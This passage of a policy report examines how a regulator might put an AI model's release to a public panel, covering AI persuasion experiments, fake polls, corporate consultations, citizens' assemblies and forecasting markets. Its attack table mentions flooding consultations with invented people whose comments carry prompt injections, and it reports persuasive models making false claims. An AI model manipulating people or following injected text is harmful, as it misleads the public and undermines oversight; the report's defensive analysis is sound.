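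AI makes rented accounts more useful because the buyer no longer needs a person to operate each one. Suppose general release of an AI system is losing an online vote by 800 votes. The developer could rent 801 accounts from people who weren't going to vote. At $50 each, the accounts would cost about $40,000, and all of them would pass every identity check.

The regulator can make renting riskier by asking randomly chosen participants to explain their vote in a short interview, preferably in person. Secret ballots that people can change until the deadline also help, as long as the owner keeps access to the account. Expiring credentials force a buyer to keep paying.

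Choosing participants by lot gives stronger protection. Westwood thinks surveys that recruit people at randomly chosen addresses are probably immune to his attack. The developer can't rent an account in advance when it doesn't know who will receive a letter. If a consultation has to be open to everyone, the regulator could also invite a separate random sample of 400 people, check them in person and ask them the same questions. If 70% of the open consultation but only 45% of the sample favours general release, the gap is far too large to be chance. Keen users of AI might just have been more likely to join the open consultation, but the regulator would still know not to treat 70% as the public's view.

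### How far AI can move opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion. In them, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of an assigned position. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

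The average conversation lasted nine minutes and moved agreement by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move it by 15.9 points. Conversations with two OpenAI models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than 200-word messages from the same models. A month after people talked to one of these models, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

The experiments also compared ways to make a model more persuasive:

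| Change | Extra points of persuasion |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's newer version of GPT-4o instead of the older one | 3.5 |
| Picking replies that a second model predicts will persuade (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Using ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

Personal information about each individual added very little to AI's persuasiveness, though people often worry about AI tailoring its arguments. Filling the conversation with factual claims mattered much more. Using a second model to pick replies also made a small model that anyone can download about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, so restricting only the biggest developers wouldn't be enough.

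This persuasion came with a loss of accuracy. In fact-checking, 81% of all the claims were rated accurate. But when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods were probably a by-product, since telling another model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a later series of experiments comparing newer models with debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours, and the best performers won up to £1,000.

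| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's main advantage seems to be volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

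Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This decline matters for a standing rule that people can revisit, but not for a vote held the day after people are persuaded.

### From paid conversations to real campaigns

People in these experiments had agreed to talk about politics, and most were paid for it, but an influence campaign must first find an audience. OpenAI has repeatedly banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, whose operators used ChatGPT for tasks such as translating posts and inventing personas. Some of the campaigns it has described, including in October 2026, drew little attention.

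OpenAI can describe only the campaigns it caught, and attention is a poor measure of whether anyone changed their mind. Still, the contrast with the experiments is large, and getting people to spend ten minutes with a text is harder than producing it.

One way around this is to corrupt a source that people already trust. On October 20, Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had fabricated survey data. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) reports that the numbers had already appeared in major polling averages, including The New York Times's, and in AI systems' answers about 15 midterm races. Wedgewood called this an "experimental project" to show the industry's weaknesses, according to *How a Fake Pollster May Have Hurt Real Candidates* (Greene, 2026). It confessed after FiftyPlusOne, which averages polls, examined its raw data and asked for comment. A fake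 poll on releasing the model could influence panel members, traders and AI delegates at once, so the regulator should ignore any poll whose raw data it can't inspect.

The regulator's panel is also unusually easy to reach, because its members have to learn a hard subject and so have a reason to ask a chatbot about it for hours. Suppose 22 of 40 members oppose general release, and ten of those opponents consult a chatbot that argues for it. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of people who had opposed a position supported it after talking to the AI. At that rate, about five members would switch, and general release would win by 23 to 17. Members who have heard the evidence may be harder to persuade than people in a short experiment, but only three would need to switch for general release to win.

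### Protecting people's judgement

Disclosure is the easiest defence to require, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. Members should still know who runs a chatbot and who pays for it, so that they can report a biased one.

People don't reliably notice falsehoods either. In the same experiments, participants' suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false. Someone else has to check the claims, which is a good reason to keep transcripts from any assistant the regulator provides.

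Limiting the length and speed of that assistant's replies should remove its advantage over people. The assistant could still do harm, because the restricted AI was still as persuasive as a coached debater. Members can also use another chatbot without these limits.

Older research gives some support for balanced briefings. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman found that equally strong arguments from opposing sides tended to cancel out, while a strong argument was usually more persuasive than a weak one, even when people heard the weak one more often. But their participants read short texts. The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims in a typical conversation, too many to answer in advance in a briefing.

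Several advisers can answer claims as they come up. Khan and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), had two AI systems argue for different answers to questions about a story that the human judges hadn't read. The judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Each question had one right answer, and software checked the debaters' quotations against the story. Debate could help members judge whether hospitals have repaired their systems, but the study is weaker evidence that it would help them decide how much risk is fair. The advisers should come from different companies, although they may still share mistakes.

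The regulator could therefore give members two assistants with opposite assignments, keep the assistants' replies short and have experts check the transcripts. It should also ask members privately for their views after each session. If opinion jumps between two sessions without new evidence, somebody has probably been talking to the members outside the sessions.

### The cheapest attack on each design

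This table covers the case where the regulator checks official documents when possible and the attacker has money but no inside help. The warning signs justify an investigation, but honest participants can produce all of them too.

| Design | Cheapest attack | How an organiser would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Sortition | Persuade members privately through chatbots once the panel starts work | Views jump between sessions; several members repeat the same unfamiliar claim |
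| AI-mediated deliberation | Flood an open consultation with invented people, some of whose comments may contain prompt injections | Answers have oddly even lengths; results differ sharply from those of a verified random sample |
| Quadratic voting | Pay a few real voters to spend all their credits on one question | Far more ballots than in a trial run put everything on that question, especially near the deadline |
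| Liquid democracy | Win over or impersonate one popular delegate | A delegate departs from an announced position; many new accounts choose the same delegate within days |
| Futarchy | Push up the price in a market with few traders, shortly before it closes | The price moves without news and away from independent forecasts; a few linked accounts do most of the buying |

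## What labs and governments have done with public input on AI

Companies and governments have held quite a few public consultations on AI since 2023, and some had a small effect on a model or a policy. So far, hardly any have been worth attacking in these ways, because the organisers were free to ignore the results.

### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains Claude partly on a constitution, a document that describes how the model should behave. In 2023 this was a list of principles, mostly chosen by employees. During training, a grader model compared two answers to a prompt and picked the one that better fit a principle. To see what would happen if the public wrote the principles, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans for rules. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes the experiment.

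The participants used Polis, where they wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators cut the list to 275 by removing statements that were hateful, irrelevant, repetitive or technically infeasible. The organisers kept the statements that had enough support in both of the opinion groups Polis found, merged similar ones and reworded them as principles. Participants asked for balanced, objective information and for answers that suit people with disabilities. The two groups disagreed about whether the common good or individual liberty should come first, so neither position was adopted. About half the ideas in the finished constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own.

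Anthropic then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. Testers found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less stereotyping in all nine social categories tested, although Anthropic called the difference small.

The comparison may understate what a public constitution could change. Anthropic used the same training prompts for both models, and later thought this was probably a mistake because some of the public's principles had little to do with those prompts. The participants also weren't typical Americans. The organisers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilot participants without that background often wrote off-topic statements.

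The model trained on the public's principles was used only for research. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it added one principle from the project to Claude's constitution, on respect for disability rights. In January 2026 it replaced the list of principles with a much longer constitution that includes the reasoning behind it. Anthropic said it had sought feedback on the new text from outside experts and earlier Claude models, but described no public vote.

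Anthropic has since consulted far more people in a looser way. An AI interviewer asked nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes and fears, according to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. Its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes discussions with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. These conversations may well influence Anthropic's staff, but they don't produce a list of demands, so outsiders can't check which ones the company met.

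### OpenAI's grants and rankings

In June 2023 OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the American public to help rank the risks of AI. OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* said the results would inform the company's model tests and release criteria. The exercise was unusually close to the regulator's question, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have said that the ranking changed any release.

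The same year, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to design democratic ways of setting rules for AI. One grant went to the team behind generative social choice, the method that produces a short list of statements. The grants paid for prototypes, and OpenAI could decide afterwards whether to use them.

A larger exercise in 2025 tested how far people agreed with the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy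 theories.

The 80% figure only partly measures support for the Model Spec. The document leaves a lot open to interpretation, and OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data about people's preferences, so some of the agreement could have come from that training.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model suggested changes and tested whether they brought the rankings closer to people's own. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals. The researcher inferred that people would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method had missed.

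OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) says the company updated its guidelines on political content. OpenAI was cautious partly because participants had judged single answers without considering the effects of a model giving millions of them. An answer that helps one user write a political message might also help someone run a mass persuasion campaign.

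The concern is reasonable, but the problem came from the study's design. OpenAI could have explained the risk to participants and asked them again. It also didn't show them the final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised their own views in them.

### Forums for Meta and its competitors

In late 2023 Meta commissioned a deliberative poll on AI chatbots from the Stanford lab that James Fishkin directs. About 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part. Most accepted chatbots that remember earlier conversations or behave like humans, as long as users know about it. Meta chose the subject and was free to decide what to do with the answers.

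The lab ran another forum in 2025, on AI agents, for a group of companies including Meta and Microsoft. Participants in the United States and India were fairly comfortable with agents for low-risk tasks but warier of using them for medical or financial decisions. One advantage of a joint forum over separate ones is that a company may be more willing to accept a costly rule if its competitors accept it too. But the companies received only advice, and each could still wait for the others to act first.

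### Three citizens' assemblies

Governments and universities have also asked randomly selected residents about AI. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly that EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised in French-speaking Switzerland. Mehr Demokratie, a German association that supports such assemblies, describes two others in *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* and *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot*.

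| | French-speaking Switzerland | Snohomish County, Washington | North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | November 2025 | Spring 2026 | April to June 2026 |
| Subject | AI in society | AI in county administration | AI and digital services for older people |
| People invited | 7,000 | At least 15,000 | 5,000 |
| Members | 40 | 29 | 78 |
| Time together | 4 days | About 40 hours | 8 days |
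| Promised response | None recorded | A reply from the county council | A debate in the state parliament, then a committee |

The Swiss organisers sent a questionnaire with their invitations, and 734 people answered it. Of these, 177 (2.5% of everyone invited) were willing and able to attend. The 40 members produced 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, an independent body to audit AI, and a tax on suppliers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They also wanted a label for work made by humans.

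Members also proposed long-term funding for AI research and named EPFL as a possible recipient. EPFL's AI Center had organised the assembly and helped pay for it, and one of its professors gave the opening talk. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and on average they left with a more favourable view of AI. Many people want more money for research, so none of this shows that anyone steered the members. However, they could have rated EPFL as neutral even if their briefing was incomplete.

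The organisers called the proposals a "working basis" for future debate, and their report mentions no government commitment to respond. The Snohomish County Council, by contrast, had agreed beforehand to respond to its assembly, which was prompted by news reports about the use of ChatGPT in local government. The members accepted that the county should use AI, but wanted people to stay responsible for decisions about residents' rights and benefits. They also asked the county to disclose which systems it uses and to test new ones in pilot projects first. The council received the final report on July 8, 2026, and still had to decide which recommendations to carry out.

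The assembly commissioned by North Rhine-Westphalia's state parliament proposed a chatbot that would answer questions about long-term care and submit applications for people. It also wanted local staff, such as neighbourhood nurses, to remain available. The parliament's president, André Kuper, called the members' work "a very valuable contribution", but this didn't commit the parliament to anything beyond the planned debate.

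All three cases are recent, and the published accounts don't record a government accepting or rejecting any particular recommendation. They are also weak precedents for a decision about a frontier model, because the members discussed how society should use AI and cope with its effects, and nobody asked them whether a company should be allowed to release a model.

### Permanent and global assemblies

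Some people want a permanent assembly instead of single events. At the University of Edinburgh, 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities and elsewhere recommended one for the UK, according to Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. Most had a professional interest in the subject, so their support is weak evidence of what a random sample of the public would want. A permanent assembly could learn from its earlier decisions, but companies would have more time to gain influence over its members unless the membership changed often.

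Frontier models affect people in countries that have no power over the developers, which is the main argument for a global assembly. A report by the campaign group Connected by Data, summarised by The Living Library, sets out five ways to involve citizens worldwide:

- have citizens review AI summits and scientific reports
- hold an independent global assembly
- organise separate dialogues around the world
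- collect views online with the help of technology
- add AI to the agenda of other deliberative processes

An independent assembly would be the most visible option, but no global authority could order a developer to follow its recommendations, and perhaps nobody would have to respond to them. A citizens' review attached to an AI summit would be less ambitious, but the governments attending could promise to respond to it before the next summit.

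### From advice to authority

Organisers can give a public process more power in steps. Suppose the panel recommends vetted access to the new model, but the regulator prefers general release.

| Power of the panel | What happens |
|---|---|
| Advice | The regulator can allow general release without explaining why |
| Duty to reply | The regulator can allow general release but must publish its reasons |
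| Default | Vetted access takes effect unless somebody overrules the panel by a deadline |
| Veto | The panel can block general release but can't order vetted access |
| Full authority | Vetted access takes effect, and the regulator has to carry it out |

The company consultations were all advisory, while Snohomish County accepted a duty to reply. A reply can be nearly worthless if it only says that a proposal is under consideration. The regulator should therefore have to accept or reject each recommendation by a fixed date and say what evidence would change its decision.

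The strength of a default depends on who can overrule it and how easily. If the head of the regulator can overrule the panel with a signature, the panel has hardly more power than it would under a duty to reply. The panel has much more power if overruling it requires a public vote in parliament.

A panel's veto over a model's release can favour either the developer or opponents of the release, depending on the voting rule. If more than 75% of a 40-member panel must vote to block the release, the developer needs only ten members on its side to go ahead. If more than 75% must approve the release, ten opponents can stop it.

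A turnout threshold can make a binding vote meaningless, as happened at Facebook. From 2009 the company, now called Meta, promised to follow user votes on its policies if at least 30% of active users took part. In December 2012 about 669,000 people voted on changes that would abolish this system, and 88% of them were against. Facebook had about a billion users, so turnout fell roughly 300 million short of the threshold, and the company went ahead with the changes.

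Meta later gave its Oversight Board the power to overrule the company's decisions on individual posts. On general policy, the board can only make recommendations, which Meta must respond to. Its members are appointed experts rather than citizens chosen by lot, but the board shows that a company can bind itself on a limited set of decisions.

The Democracy Levels framework, by Aviv Ovadya and colleagues, ranks decision-making by how much power a democratic process holds. At the lowest level, an authority decides alone. At higher levels, a democratic process first informs the authority's decisions and then makes binding ones itself. At the highest level, the process also controls which questions it takes up. This last step matters because a panel with full authority over every question it receives still has little power if the developer decides what to send it.

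The framework works reasonably well if people use it for one type of decision at a time. A company could give the public full authority over a chatbot's tone and none over releases, and an average score would hide the difference. A higher level is not necessarily better, because a binding decision by a badly briefed panel can do more harm than bad advice, and attackers have more reason to bribe or mislead members who have more power.

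Requiring officials to reply to the public's recommendations may be enough for one urgent release. For standing rules, such as the maximum acceptable risk, it would be better for the recommendations to take effect by default, because there is time to run the process well and officials couldn't quietly drop the result.

### Which questions to give an assembly

Xiyue (2026) argues in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and that they can also review afterwards whether officials acted properly. They are poorly suited to diagnosing a technical failure, which takes specialised knowledge and speed and may involve information that is dangerous to share. In an emergency, Xiyue argues, officials should act within limits that an assembly has set in advance.

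The regulator could, for example, ask a panel how large a yearly chance of a hospital shutdown is acceptable. Suppose the panel says 1%. If forecasters then estimate the chance at 0.4% under vetted access and 3% under general release, general release is ruled out. The panel could also say who should get early access and whether patients in poorer regions should pay less, since these are questions about fairness.

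Technical thresholds are harder to separate from values than this suggests. Suppose one group of forecasters puts the risk of general release at 0.5% and another puts it at 2%. Deciding whether to give the developer the benefit of the doubt is a value judgment, so the panel should make that decision when it sets the limit.

Emergencies can be handled similarly. The panel might let officials suspend a released model for up to 14 days without asking anyone, and require a public review afterwards. Reviewers would have to judge officials by what they knew at the time, which is difficult once everybody knows the outcome. The reviewers might also need to see secret evidence.

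There is less evidence that assemblies are good at setting risk limits than readers might infer from Xiyue's argument. Xiyue's example is the French climate convention, but the government had already chosen the emissions target for that convention. None of the three assemblies on AI set a numerical risk limit, and most of the Swiss proposals came without a cost estimate.

The Snohomish members at least asked useful questions. Al Hleileh, a technology executive who spoke to them, said they wanted to know who is accountable when an algorithm influences a decision about a permit or benefit, and what happens to their data when a supplier is sold. He was more used to questions about purchasing and technical compatibility. This supports giving lay members a say over responsibilities and safeguards.

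### Legitimacy without control

Critics worry that consultations make companies look democratic without reducing their power. Abiri (2026) makes this case against Anthropic in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*. Anthropic's 2023 experiment showed that the public could help write a constitution, but the company's 2026 constitution doesn't mention the experiment. Publishing a document lets people see what a company has decided, but doesn't mean they authorised the decision.

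Abiri is right about who has control, but makes the experiment sound more conclusive than it was. He describes the 50% overlap between the two constitutions as 50% divergence, and calls the public one "democratically formed". The organisers had screened out people who weren't following AI, removed most of the statements and rewritten the rest. The resulting model was also very similar to the other one, apart from the small reduction in bias. The project did have some influence on Anthropic's products, since Claude 3 had the principle on disability.

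Defenders of the companies could say that somebody has to choose the rules, and that asking 1,000 people is better than asking nobody. OpenAI and Anthropic also published data from their consultations, which makes it easier to criticise them. But *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), written by people who worked on the 2023 experiment, including several Anthropic employees, described a growing consensus that developers shouldn't be the only ones to decide how their models behave.

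Public control of the constitution would also not cover some important decisions. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* says it covers the mainline models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. Abiri notes that models for the US military might not be trained on the same document. When the Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for all lawful purposes in February 2026, Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Those limits came from its contract rather than the constitution.

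Abiri concludes that public institutions should decide such questions. But the Department of Defense is one too, and in this dispute it wanted fewer limits than the company did. So moving authority from a company to "the public" can mean very different things, depending on whether it goes to a legislature, a government department or a citizens' panel.

Consultation probably doesn't make people trust companies much more either. In the Swiss survey, only 10% of respondents had high trust in technology companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 42% for the Swiss authorities and 57% for universities. 6% thought the companies should have the main responsibility for governing AI.

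A regulator can make it easier to spot a consultation that can't change anything by announcing in advance which decision is open, who will make it and when the answer is due. An organiser that can't name anything the public might change should call the exercise market research.

### Do people accept a decision they voted against?

Even a process with real power leaves some people on the losing side, and political scientists call their willingness to accept the result losers' consent. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 181 online workers in the United States to test whether AI could increase this consent.

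Some participants first talked to an AI interviewer for about 45 minutes about their lives and their views on work. Everyone then voted on three proposals, including a $30 minimum wage and giving priority to domestic job applicants. Some also saw a chart of other people's predicted positions and had to open the profiles of three people with different views, where they could read about those people's experiences and hear them described in their own voices. Finally, the software told every participant that the vote had gone against them.

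Among people who hadn't been interviewed, those who saw the chart trusted the decision more, by 0.71 standard deviations, enough to move someone with average trust above about three quarters of those who didn't see it. They also said they understood the decision better and seemed somewhat more willing to abide by it, though the effect on willingness was smaller and could more easily be due to chance. Their views on the policies didn't change noticeably.

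The interview made people feel more heard, but it didn't significantly increase their trust. It also weakened the effect of the chart, which raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations among people who had been interviewed. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people took losing harder because they had put more into the process. If that is right, members who give up several weekends for an assembly might be especially angry when a government ignores them.

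The comparison favored the chart, because people who didn't see it got almost no explanation of the result. The decisions also had no effect on anyone's wages. Someone who accepts a simulated loss in an online study might react quite differently if a real regulator released a model they thought was dangerous.

More troublingly, the researchers fixed the results by choosing which profiles each person saw, so that the crowd appeared to support the decision. This was a sensible way to make every participant lose the vote, and the profiles came from real interviews. But the chart still increased trust in a vote whose outcome never depended on the votes. A company could use the same tool to make people feel better about a decision it had already made.

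Trust is therefore a poor measure of whether a consultation was fair. The regulator could show the losing side the winners' reasons, as in the experiment, but it should also let outsiders check the ballots and see how the organisers chose which opinions to display.

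## Combining the designs and testing them before use

Having a panel set a risk limit and forecasters estimate the risk already combines two of the designs. Forecasting can also extend a small amount of careful human judgement to many cases. This would help if the regulator chose vetted access, because a thousand laboratories, hospitals and security firms might apply, more than any jury could hear.

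### Twenty rulings for a thousand cases

Distilled human judgement is a method for this kind of problem. Buterin (2024) credits the idea to Hanson in *From Prediction Markets to Information Finance*. For every application, people or AI systems bet on how a trusted jury would rule if asked. The jury then rules on a few applications, and bets on those pay out while all others are refunded. The regulator follows the predictions.

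If the jury needs a day per application and rules on 20 of the 1,000, chosen at random, it finishes in about a month instead of four years. Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, in *Deep Funding*, compare the predictors to students who have to revise a whole course because they don't know what the exam will cover.

Refunds mean that cheating costs little on average, as in decision markets that count bets only after a coin toss. Each application has only a 2% chance of reaching the jury, and bets on the others are refunded. Suppose access is worth $50,000 to a security firm that the jury would turn down. The firm bets on a yes until the prediction changes to yes. It then has a 98% chance of getting its money back and gaining access without a jury review, and that chance is worth $49,000. To make cheating unprofitable, the firm's loss in the other 2% of cases would have to exceed $2.45 million.

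Yeung and colleagues would have the jury examine cases with volatile prices or signs of manipulation, and let anyone pay for a ruling. Say the jury takes ten random cases and ten suspicious ones, and monitors notice half of all cheats. The firm then has about a 50% chance of facing the jury, so a possible loss of $50,000 is enough to deter it. But the firm could cause odd price movements in 100 other applications. If the jury can't tell which are decoys, the firm's chance of facing it falls to about 6%.

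Twenty rulings are also a small sample. If the predictions were wrong in 100 of the 1,000 cases, there would still be a 12% chance that they matched all 20 rulings on randomly chosen cases. If an AI supplier quietly favoured ten of its own customers, there would be an 82% chance that the jury saw none of their cases.

### Sixteen films and one judge

Kleros, which runs an online court with randomly selected jurors, tried the method with real money in March 2026. Kleros co-founder Clément Lesaege was the judge. For about four weeks, 113 people traded on how he would rate 16 films if he watched them. The ratings were percentiles, so a rating of 65 meant he liked a film more than 65% of the films he had rated.

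He then watched five of them. Under the rules in Kleros' *16 Movies, 1 Judge, and a Prediction Market*, traders in the other 11 markets neither won nor lost. Kleros' *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste* (2026) reports the results.

| Film | Why he watched it | Market's prediction | His rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| *12 Angry Men* | Among the top three predictions | 71 | 27 |
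| *Alien* | Among the top three predictions | 70 | 23 |
| *Bacurau* | Among the top three predictions | 67 | 30 |
| *Judge Dredd* | Random draw | 54 | 37 |
| *Demolition Man* | His own choice | 61 | 76 |

The market was off by 32 points on average. Predictions from Criticker, a film-rating site, were off by 38, and ChatGPT was off by 42 when it had only public information. Lesaege's own ChatGPT account, which remembered his tastes, was off by 19. Guessing 50 for every film would have been off by only 22. Five films are far too few to show that the market's lead over Criticker is "a real signal, not noise", as Kleros calls it.

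Kleros partly blames the scale. Lesaege tends to remember and rate films he liked, so an average film ranks low among those he has rated. Choosing the films with the highest predictions probably made things worse, because it tends to pick out those that traders overrated. Only *Judge Dredd* was chosen at random, so the trial is almost no test of the other 11 prices. Lesaege also knew the predictions before he watched the top three films, and a regulator should hide them from its jury.

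There is somewhat better evidence that outsiders can predict a judge's conclusions. In *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, 19 forecasters predicted how the researcher Elizabeth Van Norstrand would assess claims from a history book after working on each for about 45 minutes. On the eight claims she checked, the forecasters' average was much closer to her conclusions than her own first guesses were, but forecasting cost an estimated 20% more than asking her directly. A second group, recruited from a website for paid online tasks, did about as badly as her first guesses. AI forecasts are now cheap enough to change that comparison, but the regulator would still need to test their accuracy.

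### Deep funding

A larger trial, called deep funding, is meant to divide $350,000 among 98 open-source projects that support the Ethereum blockchain, and among the software those projects depend on. Experts compare projects two at a time, traders predict the results of these comparisons, and the market prices set each project's share.

In a trial in late 2025, judges made about 700 comparisons among 45 projects. The organisers used these comparisons to settle both a contest for AI models and a market, according to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*. Of ten model builders who received money to trade with, five made a profit and three made a small loss. The organisers considered this good news. The result suggests that some builders could predict the judges' choices, but it doesn't show that the money went to the right projects.

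The jurors were hard to predict because they often disagreed. *Deepfunding jury analysis* (2025) looked at pairs of projects that exactly two jurors had compared. The two jurors chose the same project 63% of the time for Ethereum's main components, and 89% of the time for a more varied set of software. If every juror is equally likely to share the majority's view, 63% agreement means each does so about 75% of the time. Even someone who always knew the majority's view would then mispredict a single juror about one time in four.

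Finding jurors was also difficult. Allan Niemerg, who built a new app for them, reports in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that collecting the first 650 or so comparisons took about nine months. When he opened the app to the public, only about 20 people completed the whole process. One earlier juror had rated a project 999 times as valuable as another. Combined with the other jurors' answers, that rating gave the project about a quarter of all the funding, and the juror had no way to see this effect.

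Contestants described their methods in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* before the $350,000 round was settled. One of them found the juror data even sparser than before. David Gasquez, who took part in the trial run, asks in his notes, also titled *Deep Funding*, why the organisers don't skip the market and pay projects directly according to the jurors' comparisons. He also points out that the organisers have no test that could show deep funding to be worse than the alternatives.

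### From application to decision

For the release decision itself, the regulator needs a different combination. The times below are rough estimates.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| **Once a year, before any application** | |
| The organiser invites people and draws 80 by lot | 10 weeks |
| The 80 set the risk limit, the measure of success and the emergency rules | 8 days of meetings over 8 weeks |
| **For each application** | |
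| Outside testers examine the model | 3 weeks |
| Twelve forecasters estimate the results of each option | 2 weeks |
| A second lottery picks 40 of the 80, who hear the evidence and vote | 2 weekends over 2 weeks |
| The head of the regulator adopts the decision or rejects it publicly | 1 week |

Each application therefore takes eight weeks. The second lottery lets the regulator use people who already know the subject without revealing in advance which of them will vote.

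Suppose the 80 members set the yearly limit for a hospital shutdown at 1%, as in the earlier example. They use credits, as in quadratic voting, to weight the parts of the success score. They also rule out any option that at least four of the twelve forecasters put above the limit. A developer then applies, and the forecasts come back:

| Option | Median chance of a shutdown | Forecasters above the limit | Expected score |
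|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0.2% | 0 | 52 |
| Vetted access | 0.4% | 1 | 61 |
| General release | 3% | 10 | 66 |

General release has the best score, because enough new medicines can outweigh a hospital attack. The limit is meant to prevent that trade, so it rules out general release. The 40 members still have to choose between the other two options, since the score may leave out something they care about, such as whether small hospitals can afford the model. Suppose they vote 29 to 11 for vetted access, with free access for small hospitals. An AI mediator could help them draft the conditions.

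If the head of the regulator neither adopts nor publicly rejects the decision within a week, it takes effect anyway.

The forecasters, human or AI, should each work without seeing the others' numbers or any market price, because a forecaster who mostly copies the market can't serve as a check on it. ForecastBench, which tests forecasters, gives them the market price on some questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that none of the 527 forecasters tested there by August 11, 2026 had reliably beaten that price.

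### When eight weeks is too long

If criminals are already using a released model against hospitals, officials can't wait for two weekends of discussion. They could use a suspension of up to 14 days, under rules that the 80 members approved in advance:

- **Within hours:** a named official suspends access for everyone except the teams repairing hospital systems.
- **By day 3:** the forecasters estimate the risk of restoring access.
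- **By day 10:** twelve of the 80 members, drawn by lot, meet online and decide whether to extend the suspension.
- **On day 14:** access returns unless they have extended it. An extension lasts only until the full process can finish.

This works only while the developer runs the model on its own computers, because nobody can recall model weights that people have downloaded. The regulator should therefore treat publishing the weights as a separate option with a stricter limit.

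An emergency can also be a reason to widen access. In an epidemic, officials might let a few named laboratories use a withheld model for 14 days. They shouldn't be able to order general release this way, or developers would have an incentive to describe every launch as urgent.

### Where the chain is weakest

Each added step can catch mistakes, but it also gives an attacker another target. Suppose a process has five steps, each with a 95% chance of resisting an attack, and one failure is enough to change the result. The chance that all five resist is only about 77%.

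Adding a second team of forecasters makes a wrongful release harder if both teams must approve it, because an attacker then has to fool both. But if either team can rule out an option, a wrongful ban becomes easier, because a competitor who wants the model withheld has to fool only one.

In a close case, the person in this chain whom the developer could most easily influence is probably a forecaster. If exactly four of the twelve put general release above the limit, the developer needs to persuade only one of them to write 0.9% instead of 1.1%. The regulator could reduce this risk by letting the panel decide whenever a change in one forecaster's estimate would reverse the result.

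The office that writes the questions, chooses the forecasters and briefs the panel may be an even better target, because it influences every step. The regulator should give these tasks to separate organisations. Deep funding has a similar weakness, because three people decide which jurors' judgements count, and two of them come from a guild whose projects were competing for the money. The organisers call this a stopgap and have asked for suggestions.

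Checks that look independent may also rely on the same source. Niemerg used AI to estimate how much each project owes to the software it depends on. His estimates became the starting prices in the market, and they were also pre-filled on the form where project maintainers gave their own judgement. If the AI made a mistake, and neither traders nor a busy maintainer corrected it, the market and the maintainer would appear to confirm each other.

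Adding a tool to a design can cause more problems than it solves. In *Carroll Mechanisms*, Brown and McCormick (2026) tried to add tools to prediction markets to reward traders for being open about their reasoning. They couldn't find a version that met their goals without exposing the market to damaging attacks.

### What simulations can test

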